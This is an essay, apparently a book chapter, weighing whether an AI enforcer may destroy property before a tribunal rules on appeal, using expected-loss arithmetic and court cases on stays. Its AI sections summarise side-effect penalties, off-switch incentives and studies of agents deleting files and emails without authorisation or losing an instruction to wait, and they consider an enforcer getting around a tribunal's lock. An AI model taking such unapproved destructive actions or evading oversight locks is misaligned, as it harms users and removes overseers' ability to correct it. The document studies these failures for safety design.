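Destroying the plant now has an expected wrongful loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10 units. Sealing it has an expected loss of 5 + 0.9 × 0.001 × 2,000 = 6.8 units, which is 3.2 lower. If *s* is the chance of a release from a sealed guilty plant, the two options have equal expected losses when 5 + 1,800*s* = 10, which makes *s* about 0.28 percent. If the chance of a release is higher than that, demolition has the lower expected loss.

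The answer also depends on how likely the enforcer thinks it is that the plant is guilty. If that probability is *p*, and a guilty plant left running still has a 1 percent risk of a release, the expected losses are 20*p* for leaving the plant alone, 5 + 2*p* for sealing it and 100(1 − *p*) for destroying it.

| Probability of guilt | Option with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|
| Below about 28% | Leave the plant running |
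| About 28% to 93% | Seal it |
| Above about 93% | Destroy it |

When the probability is above 93 percent, destroying the plant has a lower expected loss than sealing it. At 95 percent, for example, the expected loss is 5 units for destroying it and 6.9 for sealing it. The rule still requires sealing if the mandate tolerates a 0.1 percent risk, because the seal keeps the danger within that limit.

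A defender of the rule can reply that the saving comes entirely from destroying one innocent plant in twenty. The enforcer's 0.95 estimate might also be wrong, and if the true figure is 0.90, sealing is better. Sealing every plant produces a ruling on each one, so people can check whether 19 in 20 are guilty. An enforcer that demolishes first loses much of the evidence that could show it is overconfident.

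### Seals that fail

The calculation depends on the seal holding, and seals do fail. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its reactor at Yongbyon and the plant there that separates plutonium from spent fuel, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitored the freeze with seals and cameras. In December 2002, North Korea removed the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. After a new agreement, American experts supervised the disabling of the site, and in June 2008 North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of foreign journalists. By 2013 it appeared to have restarted the reactor, using river water for cooling instead of the tower.

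The seals couldn't keep North Korea out of its own buildings, but they made it obvious that it had gone back in. Other governments then had no response they were willing to use. An AI enforcer stronger than any government would have one, but it would have to reach the plant in time. An alarm is enough if a guilty operator needs six hours to get the pathogen out and the enforcer arrives in one. If the operator needs only five minutes, the enforcer has to post guards inside or sterilise the tanks.

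Irreversible measures are not always more effective than reversible ones. Blowing up the cooling tower was permanent, but it delayed the reactor less than a lasting freeze would have.

A seal can also create danger. A guilty operator who expects to lose the appeal has 30 days to use the pathogen before losing it. The enforcer has to include this risk in its estimate of *s*, which may then exceed 0.28 percent. Demolishing first doesn't remove the incentive, because operators who expect demolition without a hearing have a reason to use the pathogen before the enforcer arrives.

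### Custody that leaks

Keeping a technology's designs in custody creates a risk of theft. If one archive holds the only copy, it can be lost to a single theft or fire.

Cryptographers have a partial solution called secret sharing. They split a file into, say, three shares so that any two can reconstruct it and one alone reveals nothing. Suppose the tribunal, the enforcer and a neutral archive each hold a share, and each share has an independent 1 percent chance of being stolen. A thief needs at least two shares to obtain the designs, and the chance of both being stolen is about 0.03 percent. The same arithmetic applies to accidental loss. The tribunal and the archive can also return the designs to the community even if the enforcer refuses.

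The community itself shouldn't hold one of the three shares. If it were guilty, it would need to steal only one more, and its chance of doing so would be about 2 percent, higher than with a single archive.

Some designs may be too dangerous even for this arrangement. If a stolen file would let anyone make a pathogen that kills a billion people, 0.03 percent is a large risk, and it lasts as long as the shares exist. Erasure might then be the least irreversible measure that contains the danger, and the enforcer would have to explain why.

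### Temporary measures that spread and last

The table above supports the objection that an enforcer will use reversible measures too readily. If the enforcer can only demolish the plant or leave it alone, demolition becomes the better option when the probability of guilt reaches about 83 percent. If it can also seal the plant, it starts acting at 28 percent, and at that probability nearly three out of four owners whose plants it seals are innocent. Each innocent owner loses about 5 units instead of 100, but many more innocent owners may be affected.

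Reversible measures also tend to outlast their purpose. The 1946 relocation of the people of Bikini Atoll, for example, was supposed to be temporary. In the plant example, this could happen if the tribunal kept announcing that it needed another 30 days. Each time, the cost of the seal so far is sunk, and another month at 6.8 still looks better than demolition at 10. The enforcer could therefore renew the seal forever, with each renewal looking reasonable. After 20 months at 5 units a month, the seal has cost the owners as much as the plant is worth.

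So the seal should expire on a fixed date. The plant should then reopen under guard unless the enforcer produces new evidence or the owners caused the delay. It would also help to charge the owners' lost production to the enforcer's budget, because an enforcer that pays nothing for sealing plants will do it too readily.

### Training AI agents to avoid irreversible effects

An AI enforcer would have to follow the rule while under pressure to complete its task. Researchers have worked for years on a simpler version of this problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Designers forget to specify some of the things they care about, so an agent rewarded only for crossing a room quickly breaks a vase that is in its way.

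Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward for making other states of the world harder to reach. They define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps needed to get from *x* to *y*, γ is a discount between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over everything the agent could do. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty compares the actual state *s* with a baseline state *s′*, averaging the lost reachability over all states *x* in the set S:

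d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The agent receives its ordinary reward minus β times this penalty. With a suitable β, it walks around the vase but still breaks eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

The choice of baseline affects what the agent has reason to do. If the baseline is how things stood at the start, the agent has a reason to prevent anyone from changing anything irreversibly, including a person about to eat their sushi. An enforcer trained this way might stop a community from pulling down its own old theatre. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, and by projecting the results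 of both forward to catch delayed effects.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised the idea in a method called attainable utility preservation. Their worry is close to the one behind premise 3: if an agent has already made the right goal impossible, "correction is futile". They give the agent a set of side goals and penalise any change in how well it could pursue them:

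penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for side goal *i* after taking action *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes R(s, a) − λ × penalty / scale, where the scale is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). Suppose there are two side goals, and acting instead of doing nothing lowers the first one's value from 10 to 4 and leaves the second's at 6. The penalty is 6 and the scale is 16, so with λ at 0.67 the action reduces the agent's reward by about 0.25.

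The penalty covers gains as well as losses, so that the agent has no incentive to protect its future options by disabling its off-switch. Turner and colleagues generated the side goals at random, and in small grid worlds as few as five produced cautious behaviour. But the simplest version of their agent failed the off-switch test, because the effect of disabling the switch came one step too late for the penalty to capture fully.

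Both penalties measure what the agent could still do, which may be very different from what the appellant could still do. If an enforcer could rebuild the plant for 20 units, demolition would barely reduce its own options, even if it never rebuilds anything and the owners can't afford to. Doing nothing also incurs no penalty. A release that would have happened without the enforcer adds nothing to the penalty, so the main reward has to account for that danger.

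*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts these ideas to language models. It uses attainable utility preservation to limit side effects, and ranks that limit below deference to humans, access to the off-switch and truthful reporting, but above the task. The measure works for chats of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but extending it to agents that use tools for hours remains an open problem.

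Other work examines the plan before the agent acts. Zhai and colleagues calculate what share of a task's actions can be reversed. This share depends only on the tools, so it can be known in advance. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out the steps for undoing a tool call and shows them to whoever must approve the call. An enforcer could similarly file its restoration plan with the tribunal before it touches the plant.

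### How often agents destroy things without asking

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often agents took destructive actions that nobody had approved in simulated workplaces. The instructions were deliberately confusing, but there was always a safe way to finish the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took a destructive action in 2.9 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. When OpenAI gave the models a written policy on when to stop and ask the user, none of the four models tested took a destructive action. Even with the policy, Astra still produced some unwanted outcome, such as leaked data or an unauthorised purchase, in 3.0 percent of cases.

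*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports higher rates for a broader category, actions the user had not authorised. In one scenario, the user asks for a tidy-up of a folder that contains some junk and the only copy of a set of passwords, and the agent deletes the passwords too. Over about 7,500 runs, three products that let agents proceed freely had rates between 5.4 and 27.7 percent, depending on the model. A fourth, which asks before continuing, had rates between 0.2 and 4.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 percent depending on the product it ran in. This suggests that requiring a pause prevents many unauthorised actions, which is encouraging because a pause is easier to impose than good judgment.

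A pause works only while the agent keeps to it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) recounts how the agent OpenClaw deleted the emails of a safety director at Meta, who had told it to wait for her approval. By her account, the agent had condensed its record of the conversation and lost the instruction. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells an agent not to bother asking before it deletes one unimportant file. In its saved note, the agent extends this permission to acting without approval "even for irreversible actions".

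Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the model's internal activity indicated awareness that these were transgressions. An enforcer may therefore disobey an instruction to wait even when it remembers it, so the instruction is safer in a separate system that controls the explosives than in the enforcer's memory.

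Public descriptions of agents seldom show a way to undo or appeal an agent's actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 papers and technical documents, 40 of which clearly showed which tools the agents could use. Only 6 clearly showed a checkpoint before a consequential action, 2 a way to recover from one, and 1 a way for an affected person to contest one. That last example came from general design research, so none of the 63 clearly described a working agent whose actions an affected person could appeal. One person did most of the classification, and the systems may have safeguards that their makers didn't describe.

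## Stays granted case by case

An AI enforcer may demolish the plant before the tribunal rules, as premise 2 predicts, even when it could seal it instead. A tribunal with the power to grant stays can prevent this, and premise 2 is false in each case where it grants one and the enforcer obeys.

Courts mostly grant stays case by case. The appellant asks for one, and the court briefly reviews the dispute and decides whether the action can wait. This review is less reliable than a full hearing, so an appellant who is denied a stay can lose the plant before winning the appeal.

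### The four factors in *Nken v. Holder*

The leading American case concerns deportation. Jean Marc Nken, a citizen of Cameroon, entered the United States in 2001 and applied for asylum, claiming that he had suffered persecution for protesting against his government. An immigration judge did not believe him. Nken tried three times to reopen the case, and on the third attempt he asked a court of appeals to hold off his deportation while it reviewed the matter. The court refused without comment. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), which FindLaw publishes in full, the Supreme Court sent the request back and told the lower court to consider four factors:

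1. whether the applicant has strongly shown that they are likely to win;
2. whether they will suffer irreparable injury without a stay;
3. whether a stay will substantially injure the other parties;
4. where the public interest lies.

The likelihood of winning and the irreparable injury matter most, and a mere possibility of either is not enough. Even an applicant who faces irreparable injury has no right to a stay, because the court must still weigh the other factors.

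The government had wanted a much harder test. Under a 1996 statute, no court may "enjoin" a deportation without clear and convincing evidence that the law prohibits it, and the government argued that this covered stays. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for seven justices, answered that courts grant stays because they lack the time to decide the case properly, so a test that made them decide it first would defeat the purpose. Without stays, Roberts wrote, a court would have to choose between "justice on the fly" and what might be an "idle ceremony". The second phrase comes from a 1942 case about radio broadcasting, and its meaning is close to that of "empty appeal" in the argument about the AI enforcer. Justice Samuel Alito dissented because he thought a stay was a kind of injunction and that Congress had intended most people to appeal from abroad.

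The Court was less generous about irreparable injury. Until 1996, leaving the country ended a person's appeal, so the law normally put deportation on hold until the appeal was over. Congress then allowed appeals to continue after deportation and dropped the automatic hold. The Court concluded that deportation is a serious burden but "not categorically irreparable". People can continue their appeals from abroad, and the government can bring back those who win and restore their immigration status. An applicant therefore has to show some further harm, particular to their own case. (In *Chafin v. Chafin*, a 2013 custody case, the Court worried that judges would grant stays as a matter of course if a child's departure ended the appeal.)

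In effect the Court classed deportation as reversible. If that is right, it matters much less that the deportation comes before the ruling.

### What the government told the Court

The Court's source on whether people who win actually come back was a page of the government's brief. There the Solicitor General's office, which represents the government before the Supreme Court, wrote that "by policy and practice" the government helped such people return. But several immigrants' organisations had told the Court that return was extremely difficult even after a win, and that no visa or other formal procedure existed for it.

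*Seeking a Judicial Stay of Removal in the Court of Appeals* (Realmuto, Chicco and colleagues, 2012) describes how internal emails undermined the government's claim. The paper takes a side, since advocates wrote it for lawyers seeking stays, but it quotes the government's own documents. Immigrants' advocates sued for the records in 2011, and a judge ordered the government to release emails its lawyers had exchanged while preparing the brief. In one email, a lawyer doubted that the immigration agency had any established "procedure" for returns and described a case-by-case practice. A chart of people who had won from abroad identified nobody who had already come back for further hearings. After one man on the chart won his appeal, an immigration judge closed the proceedings because further action was "meaningless" now that he was gone. The emails also listed circumstances in which the government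 would not bring back Nken himself.

In April 2012 the Solicitor General's office wrote to the Court to correct the statement. The office was "not confident" that the process had been as consistently effective as the brief implied, and it admitted that the phrase about policy and practice suggested something more formal than existed. In a written directive issued two months earlier, the immigration agency had promised help only to permanent residents and to people whose presence it considered necessary for further proceedings. Most of those who returned had to pay their own fare.

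The organisations asked the Court to delete the passages that relied on the brief. Lower courts still quote those passages. In *Sarkisov v. Bondi*, in May 2025, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cited the "not categorically irreparable" line without mentioning the correction and refused a stay that the government had not opposed. Arsen Sarkisov's two-page motion gave no reasons, so the court would probably have refused the stay anyway.

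The correction undermines only part of the Court's reasoning, because people can still appeal from abroad. But someone who wins that appeal and cannot return has much the same problem as the owners of a demolished plant.

### Abrego Garcia's return

A widely publicized case in 2025 tested the assumption that courts can undo a deportation. In 2019 an immigration judge had barred the government from deporting Kilmar Abrego Garcia, a Salvadoran living in Maryland, to El Salvador, because he would probably face persecution there. On 15 March 2025 the government flew him there anyway, and El Salvador held him in a prison for terrorism suspects. The government called the deportation an "administrative error" and also alleged that he belonged to the gang MS-13, which he denied.

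Unlike Nken, who was waiting for a ruling, Abrego Garcia had already won one. The government still argued that American courts could not grant him relief once he had crossed the border. In a statement published with the Supreme Court's order in *Noem v. Abrego Garcia* (2025), Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that this argument would let the government deport and imprison anyone, including citizens, as long as it acted before a court could intervene. Premises 2 and 3 together create this danger in practice, because if late relief is impossible, an enforcer can escape review by acting before a court does.

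The Court did not accept that relief was impossible. On 10 April it required the government to "facilitate" his release and to handle his case as if it had never sent him away. But the trial judge had also ordered the government to "effectuate" his return, and the justices told her to clarify that word, with deference to the president's conduct of foreign affairs. A duty to facilitate is roughly a duty to try, so the government could comply and still fail to get him back, because El Salvador held him.

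Kilmar Ábrego García returned to the United States in June 2025, almost three months after he left, and immediately faced a human smuggling charge. ABC News' *A timeline of key events in Kilmar Ábrego García's fight* (2026) reports that immigration officers detained him again and tried to deport him to a series of African countries, that a judge dismissed the smuggling case in May 2026 after finding evidence of "vindictive prosecution", and that the government contested the dismissal. A hearing in October was expected to determine whether he would go to Liberia, but Scripps News' *A hearing on Kilmar Ábrego Garcia’s deportation case is abruptly canceled* (2026) reported that it never took place. He left for Spain voluntarily in late November.

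The Court in *Nken* was right that the government can bring a deported person back. But bringing Kilmar Abrego Garcia back took a Supreme Court order and enormous publicity, and most deported people have neither. His return also did not restore his earlier life. Before March 2025 he had a work permit and lived with his family, and afterwards he spent much of his time in custody or fighting the government in court.

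The custody problem would also arise in the valley. If the AI enforcer moves the valley's people to a territory whose rulers refuse to let them leave, it may be unable to obey an order to return them, at least without fighting those rulers. Before a ruling, it should put people or objects only where it can retrieve them by itself.

### A formula for stays

The four factors cover what a court should consider but not how to weigh one against another. In 1978 the legal scholar John Leubsdorf proposed that judges ruling on preliminary injunctions, which forbid or require something until the trial is over, should minimise the expected irreparable loss from a wrong decision. Judge Richard Posner turned the idea into a formula in a 1986 opinion, *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products*, which also concerned a preliminary injunction. The formula works equally well for stays.

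Let P be the appellant's chance of winning. Let H₁ be the harm to the appellant if the tribunal refuses the stay and the appellant turns out to be right. Let H₂ be the harm to everyone else if the tribunal grants the stay and the appellant turns out to be wrong. The tribunal should grant the stay if

P × H₁ > (1 − P) × H₂.

H₁ and H₂ include only harm that the final ruling cannot repair. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing a stay, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting one.

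Suppose the owners of the plant ask for a 30-day stay with no seal, and a guilty plant left running has a 5 percent chance of releasing the pathogen in that time. The owners win if the plant is innocent, so P is 0.1. H₁ is the plant's value of 100 units, and H₂ is 5 percent of 2,000, which is also 100. The expected harm is 0.1 × 100 = 10 if the tribunal refuses the stay and 0.9 × 100 = 90 if it grants it, so the tribunal should refuse. Since the two harms are equal, the owners would need a better than even chance of winning to get the stay.

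Suppose the tribunal offers a stay on condition that the plant remains sealed. The expected loss from sealing was 6.8 units, so the comparison is 10 against 6.8 and the stay passes. The 5-unit loss from the seal itself doesn't fit the formula neatly, because the owners bear it whether or not they are guilty. Subtracting the innocent owners' share from both sides gives 9.5 against 6.3, which leaves the difference unchanged. With the seal, the owners need only about a 7 percent chance of winning, compared with 50 percent without it. An appellant with a weak case might therefore do better to offer a good seal than to argue that the case is strong.

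Some courts already make this kind of trade-off without numbers. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, in *Rojas-Espinoza v. Bondi* (2025), describes the *Nken* factors as a "continuum". Irreparable harm must be probable in every case. An applicant who is very likely to win then need only show that the public interest does not weigh heavily against a stay, while one with only a substantial case must show that the balance of hardships tips sharply in their favor.

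Judge Luther Swygert dissented from Posner's opinion, partly because he thought the formula would displace the trial judge's discretion. When an AI enforcer already attaches probabilities to its suspicions, I expect the more serious worry to be that the tribunal may have no numbers to put into the formula except the enforcer's.

*Nken* shows how that can go wrong. Suppose the enforcer assures the tribunal that it rebuilds any plant it wrongly destroys. If the tribunal believes this, H₁ falls from 100 to perhaps 20 units, the production lost during rebuilding, and even the sealed stay fails at 2 against 6.8. But if the enforcer keeps its promise only one time in four, H₁ averages 80, and the stay should have passed at 8 against 6.8. Before giving the promise any weight, the tribunal should therefore ask how many plants the enforcer has rebuilt.

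A tribunal could check P, the enforcer's estimate of an owner's chance of winning an appeal, against how often owners win. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who agreed with the majority in *Nken*, complained that nobody had given the Court figures on how many stays judges grant or how often the people who get them go on to win. If the tribunal kept such figures and found that owners given a 10 percent chance won 30 percent of the time, it would know to correct the enforcer's estimates.

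Deciding on a stay also takes time. In *Rojas-Espinoza*, a family from Peru filed a motion that barely mentioned the merits of their case. Under the Ninth Circuit's rules, filing the motion paused their deportation until the judges decided it. Court staff held the motion until the appeal was ready for argument, so the pause lasted ten months. Three judges refused the stay in October 2025 and criticised the practice, but the court put their order on hold in November.

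The plant's neighbours could not tolerate that sort of delay unless the plant were sealed. If the 5 percent risk is spread evenly over 30 days, each day of waiting adds an expected loss of 3 units, and by the fourth day the total exceeds the 10 units that waiting could save. With a seal, the expected daily loss is less than a quarter of a unit. The enforcer should therefore seal the plant first, which gives the tribunal time to consider the stay properly.

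### The White House ballroom

An actor that keeps working while the courts deliberate can change their decision. In October 2025 the US government began to demolish the East Wing of the White House to make room for a ballroom. News From The States' *US Supreme Court lets Trump move ahead with his White House ballroom* (2026) dates the demolition to October, while JURIST's *US Supreme Court clears way for Trump White House ballroom* (2026) dates it to December. According to the Supreme Court in *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026), the project started in October and the government completed the demolition in December.

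The National Trust for Historic Preservation, a nonprofit that Congress chartered in 1949, sued on 12 December, according to Roll Call's *White House ballroom construction can proceed, SCOTUS says* (2026). The Trust argued that the president could not build the ballroom without approval from Congress. By then it was too late to save the East Wing, and the injunction the Trust later won covered only the new building.

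The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused the Trust's first request for an injunction in February 2026. The Trust asked again on 5 March, and on 31 March the judge ordered a halt to above-ground construction, except for work strictly necessary for security. On 17 April the appeals court suspended that order while it considered the government's appeal. On 7 August it upheld the order but let the suspension run until 21 August. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket, the government applied for a further suspension on 13 August, and Roberts granted a temporary one on 21 August. Ten days later the full Court voted five to four, with Roberts dissenting, to replace it with a longer one.

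These suspensions, which lawyers also call stays, paused the court's order and let the builders continue. The stay that the plant's owners want would have the opposite effect.

Construction continued during this time, and by mid-August the government described the project as 65 percent complete, with a structure five storeys deep and 70 feet high. A crew of 250 had worked 20 hours a day, seven days a week, for four months, and the government had spent or committed $200 million of the $400 million cost. PBS NewsHour's *Supreme Court chief justice allows work on Trump's $400M White House ballroom* reports that the Trust's lawyers accused the White House of trying to "outrun the courts". The government said it wanted to stay ahead of schedule and under budget.

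The majority thought the Trust probably lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because the Trust relied on a single member who would dislike looking at the ballroom. The majority did not decide whether the construction was legal. Roberts thought this member, an architectural historian who often visits the White House, had a real enough injury for standing. He also thought the construction was "likely unlawful", because a statute forbids new buildings on federal parkland in Washington without Congress's express authority.

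The order lasts only until the Supreme Court has finished with the government's request for a full review, but Axios' *Supreme Court allows Trump's ballroom construction to proceed* (2026) called it "likely the final word on the project". JURIST reported that the builders expected to finish the frame by November 2026, so if the Trust eventually wins, the building will already be standing.

The plant's owners would easily have standing because they own the plant. But one of the harms the majority counted against a halt would apply to them. The government had warned that stopping work on a partly built structure could cause engineering problems, and the structure had reached that stage largely because work continued during the case.

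Demolition works the same way. Suppose the enforcer needs ten days to take the plant apart and destroys 10 units of value each day. Before it starts, the sealed stay passes at 10 against 6.8. After four days only 60 units are left to save, and the stay fails at 6 against 6.8, assuming the figure for the seal hasn't changed. An enforcer that wants to avoid a stay has a reason to hurry, and a fast one may avoid it without meaning to. The tribunal could remove this advantage by valuing the plant as it stood when the owners filed their appeal, though it would then sometimes grant a stay that no longer saves enough to justify it.

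### Harm to the government

The Supreme Court also found that the injunction would irreparably harm the government. Yaradi (2026), in *The Regrettable Rebirth of “Irreparable Harm to the Government”*, criticises the broader idea that a court irreparably harms the government whenever it blocks something the government wants to do. Yaradi traces this idea to a 1977 opinion in which Justice William Rehnquist, acting alone, revived a state law that a lower court had blocked. The Court took up the idea in 2012 and extended it in *Trump v. CASA* in June 2025. Yaradi argues that the original reasons for it generally don't cover the actions for which the Trump administration has sought emergency help. One difference is that a legislature passed the state law, whereas many recent disputes are about a president's orders.

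If the government always suffers irreparable harm, it always satisfies one of the two most important factors. Yaradi finds that the Court has often then neglected the harm to the other side, so challengers must be clearly right on the law to win. In 2025, the Court ruled against the president in five of its 25 emergency decisions on the administration's actions. That figure alone is weak evidence of bias, because the government chooses which defeats to take to the Supreme Court and presumably picks the ones it expects the Court to reverse.

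The ballroom opinion offers a partial reply. The majority began with a general point, that a court that probably lacked authority to hear the case should not block another branch of government. But it then relied on sworn statements about particular harms. Officials had stated that the ballroom's height and mass would shield a military installation underneath, that each day of delay hampered the Secret Service, and that a longer construction period would give foreign spies more time to study the site. The majority weighed these harms against one person's distaste for a building.

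Roberts answered that the government had earlier described the security reasons for the underground work as "independent" of the ballroom, and that the injunction already allowed any above-ground work needed to protect the underground installation. The majority replied that the installation still needed a structure roughly the size of the ballroom on top. Judges can examine a dispute about how much construction a bunker needs, but a presumption that every delay is irreparable leaves them little to examine.

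The presumption would be especially damaging in the plant case, because the sealed stay passes by only 3.2 units. If the tribunal counted a fixed 4 units against every stay for the injury to the enforcer's authority, the owners would lose no matter what they proved about that injury.

Stays can do some general harm. If communities learn that any appeal delays enforcement by a month, some will file hopeless appeals to gain time. Under *Nken*, a court may count it against applicants that they have prolonged their case by abusing the process. A tribunal could estimate the harm by checking whether weak appeals become more common after it grants stays, and charge accordingly.

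### When the enforcer ignores the stay

An Arizona court sentenced the brothers Karl and Walter LaGrand to death for murdering a bank manager in 1982. A treaty required the authorities to tell the brothers, who were German citizens, that they could ask the German consulate for help, but the authorities had not done so. Arizona executed Karl in February 1999. On 2 March, the day before Walter's execution, Germany sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears disputes between states. The next day the judges issued an interim order that the United States should take all measures at its disposal to keep Walter alive until they had decided the case.

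The federal government passed the order on to Arizona's governor without comment. Its lawyers told the US Supreme Court that such orders were not binding, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene. Arizona executed Walter LaGrand that day.

In June 2001 the International Court of Justice ruled for Germany. It held that the United States had violated the treaty, that the court's interim orders are binding, and that the United States had not done all it could to comply. By then Walter LaGrand, whose execution the court had ordered stayed, had been dead for more than two years.

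Even after the International Court of Justice established that its orders were binding, states did not always obey them. In July 2008 the court ordered the United States to prevent the execution of José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, and Texas executed him about three weeks later.

A disobeyed stay leaves everyone where they would have been if the tribunal had refused it. If the enforcer obeys half the time, a stay is worth half as much to the owners. The formula still gives the same answer, because disobedience reduces the risk from delay by the same proportion. A tribunal should therefore keep granting stays against an unreliable enforcer, but the owners shouldn't rely on them.

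The designers of an AI enforcer can avoid some of what went wrong for LaGrand. The mandate can state from the start that stays are binding, so that the question is settled before any demolition. The tribunal can also send a stay directly to the system that would carry out the action. In LaGrand's case, the international court addressed its order to the United States, but Arizona held the prisoner. Separate systems for deciding, checking and acting, as Neyman suggests, would create a similar gap if the tribunal could give orders only to the system that decides.

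In *Nken*, Roberts explained that an injunction directs someone's conduct, whereas a stay suspends the authority to act. For human officials the difference is mostly legal, since an official who has lost the authority to deport someone still has the means to do it. Engineers could design an AI enforcer so that losing the authority to act also removes the ability. Demolition equipment, for example, could run only with a current authorisation that the tribunal can withdraw, and could check for a stay immediately before starting. If it couldn't reach the tribunal, it wouldn't start, so the enforcer would gain nothing by blocking the message.

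Such a lock would probably be good at stopping mistakes, such as an agent losing its instruction to wait. It would be much less reliable against an enforcer that wanted to get around it, because a system stronger than any government could presumably build other equipment or persuade someone to do the demolition by hand. Its developers would therefore also have to train the enforcer to respect stays, and test it on cases where it is confident that the tribunal is wrong, since it would wait anyway if it agreed.

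Locking the equipment until the tribunal gives permission also has a drawback. If a guilty plant's tanks begin to leak when the tribunal can't be reached, the equipment will stand idle while the pathogen escapes. Someone has to be able to open the lock in an emergency, and if that is the enforcer, the owners are again relying on its judgment.

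## Automatic stays and the exception for emergencies

An *automatic stay* suspends an enforcement action without a judge having to order it. It begins when someone files an appeal, or when the enforcer announces a planned action and a fixed waiting period starts. European lawyers call this *suspensive effect*. If automatic stays covered every irreversible action and the AI enforcer obeyed them, premise 2 would be false, because the enforcer would never take such an action before the tribunal ruled. But legal systems that use automatic stays make exceptions, often for emergencies, and stopping emergencies is the main reason anyone wants an AI enforcer.

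### Appellants who can't yet show that they will win

An appellant who asks a judge for a stay has to make a good case early, because the chance of winning is one of the two most important *Nken* factors. The plant's owners may have little evidence on the first day. The enforcer may hold the shipping records that would clear them, and it estimates their chances at one in ten. At that stage, a judge would find it hard to tell an innocent owner from a guilty one.

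How much this matters depends on how well the tribunal can tell them apart in a hurry. Suppose every stay comes with a seal, as before. An innocent owner with a stay loses 5 units to the seal. A guilty plant with a stay costs 5 units plus 2 for the risk of a release. An innocent owner without a stay loses 100. If stays are automatic, the expected loss is 6.8 units per plant. If the tribunal decides case by case, and grants stays to 60 percent of innocent owners and 20 percent of guilty ones, the expected loss is

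0.1 × (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 100) + 0.9 × 0.2 × 7 ≈ 5.6.

If the tribunal's quick review is no better than a coin toss, the figure is 8.4.

Case-by-case stays do better on average than automatic stays when a quick review is informative, and worse when it isn't. But even in the favourable example, four in ten innocent owners lose their plants and then win their appeals. Automatic stays would have saved all of those plants, but would have raised the average loss by 1.2 units per plant. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether a right of appeal is a policy for keeping average losses down or a promise to each appellant.

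### Expulsion cases in Strasbourg

Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people whose Convention rights a state has violated to an "effective remedy" before a national authority. In a series of expulsion cases, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg held that this remedy must include an automatic stay for at least some kinds of harm.

In 1999 Belgian police used a ruse to bring a group of Slovak Roma, including the Čonka family, to a police station in Ghent. The police arrested the group there, and the authorities deported them to Slovakia within days. The family could have asked the Conseil d'État, Belgium's highest administrative court, for a stay under an "extremely urgent" procedure, which could produce a decision in one day. The law let officials deport people without waiting for that decision, although both sides accepted that in practice the decision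 came first.

In *Čonka v. Belgium* (2002), a European Court of Human Rights case, four of the seven judges held that Belgium's system of discretionary stays was not an effective remedy against collective expulsion, meaning the removal of foreigners as a group without a real examination of each person's case. They reasoned that a state may not carry out a measure with potentially irreversible effects before a national authority has examined whether it complies with the Convention. They saw two faults in the Belgian system. First, a judge with discretion over stays may wrongly refuse one, and the appellant may then win after being deported. Second, even if judges never made that mistake, a right has to be a guarantee and not "a mere statement of intent or a practical arrangement". Belgium relied on a registrar contacting the immigration office to find out when the flight was due, and nobody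 could say what would happen if the registrar forgot.

The family's lawyers put the success rate of urgent requests at 1.36 percent, while the government reported stays in 25.22 percent of cases over two years. Neither figure measures how often judges wrongly refused a stay, since a low rate could also come from many hopeless requests.

Belgium replied that it had already tried automatic stays. Appeals to the Conseil d'État used to suspend deportation, and people soon filed so many just to gain time that the legislature abolished the rule in 1991. The European Court of Human Rights answered that states must organise their courts to handle the appeals. This answer seems incomplete, because extra judges shorten the delay without removing the reason to seek it. The owners of the plant have less reason to seek delay, because they lose production for every month the plant stays sealed, whereas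 a person facing deportation gains another month in the country from even a hopeless appeal. The people of the valley are more like the asylum-seekers, since a stay lets them remain at home.

According to the European Database of Asylum Law's *Čonka v Belgium*, the committee of European governments that supervises compliance with the court's rulings did not accept Belgium's corrective measures until December 2011. Nine years later, the court found that Belgium had deported a man to Sudan despite a domestic court's order suspending the removal. This made his successful appeal ineffective, according to a summary from UNHCR (2020), the UN refugee agency.

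In 2007, after *Čonka*, the court ruled on the case of Gebremedhin, an Eritrean asylum-seeker whom France had refused to admit. It held that someone who faces a real risk of torture or ill-treatment abroad must have access to a remedy that automatically suspends removal. France's lawyers later accepted that, without an interim order from the court, French authorities could not have put the matter right, because the appeal did not suspend removal.

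The limits of the rule came from the case of an 18-year-old who had spent most of his life in French Guiana, an overseas territory of France. Police arrested him on 25 January 2007. At 3:11 the next afternoon he asked the local administrative court to stop his removal, and at 4 o'clock the authorities deported him to Brazil. Nearly nine months later, after he had paid a smuggler to bring him home, the court annulled the removal order because French law had protected him from expulsion.

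In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of De Souza Ribeiro v. France*, decided in December 2012, the judges set out which risks require an automatic stay:

| What the person says expulsion would cause | Must the stay be automatic? |
|---|---|
| Torture or ill-treatment | Yes |
| Death | Yes |
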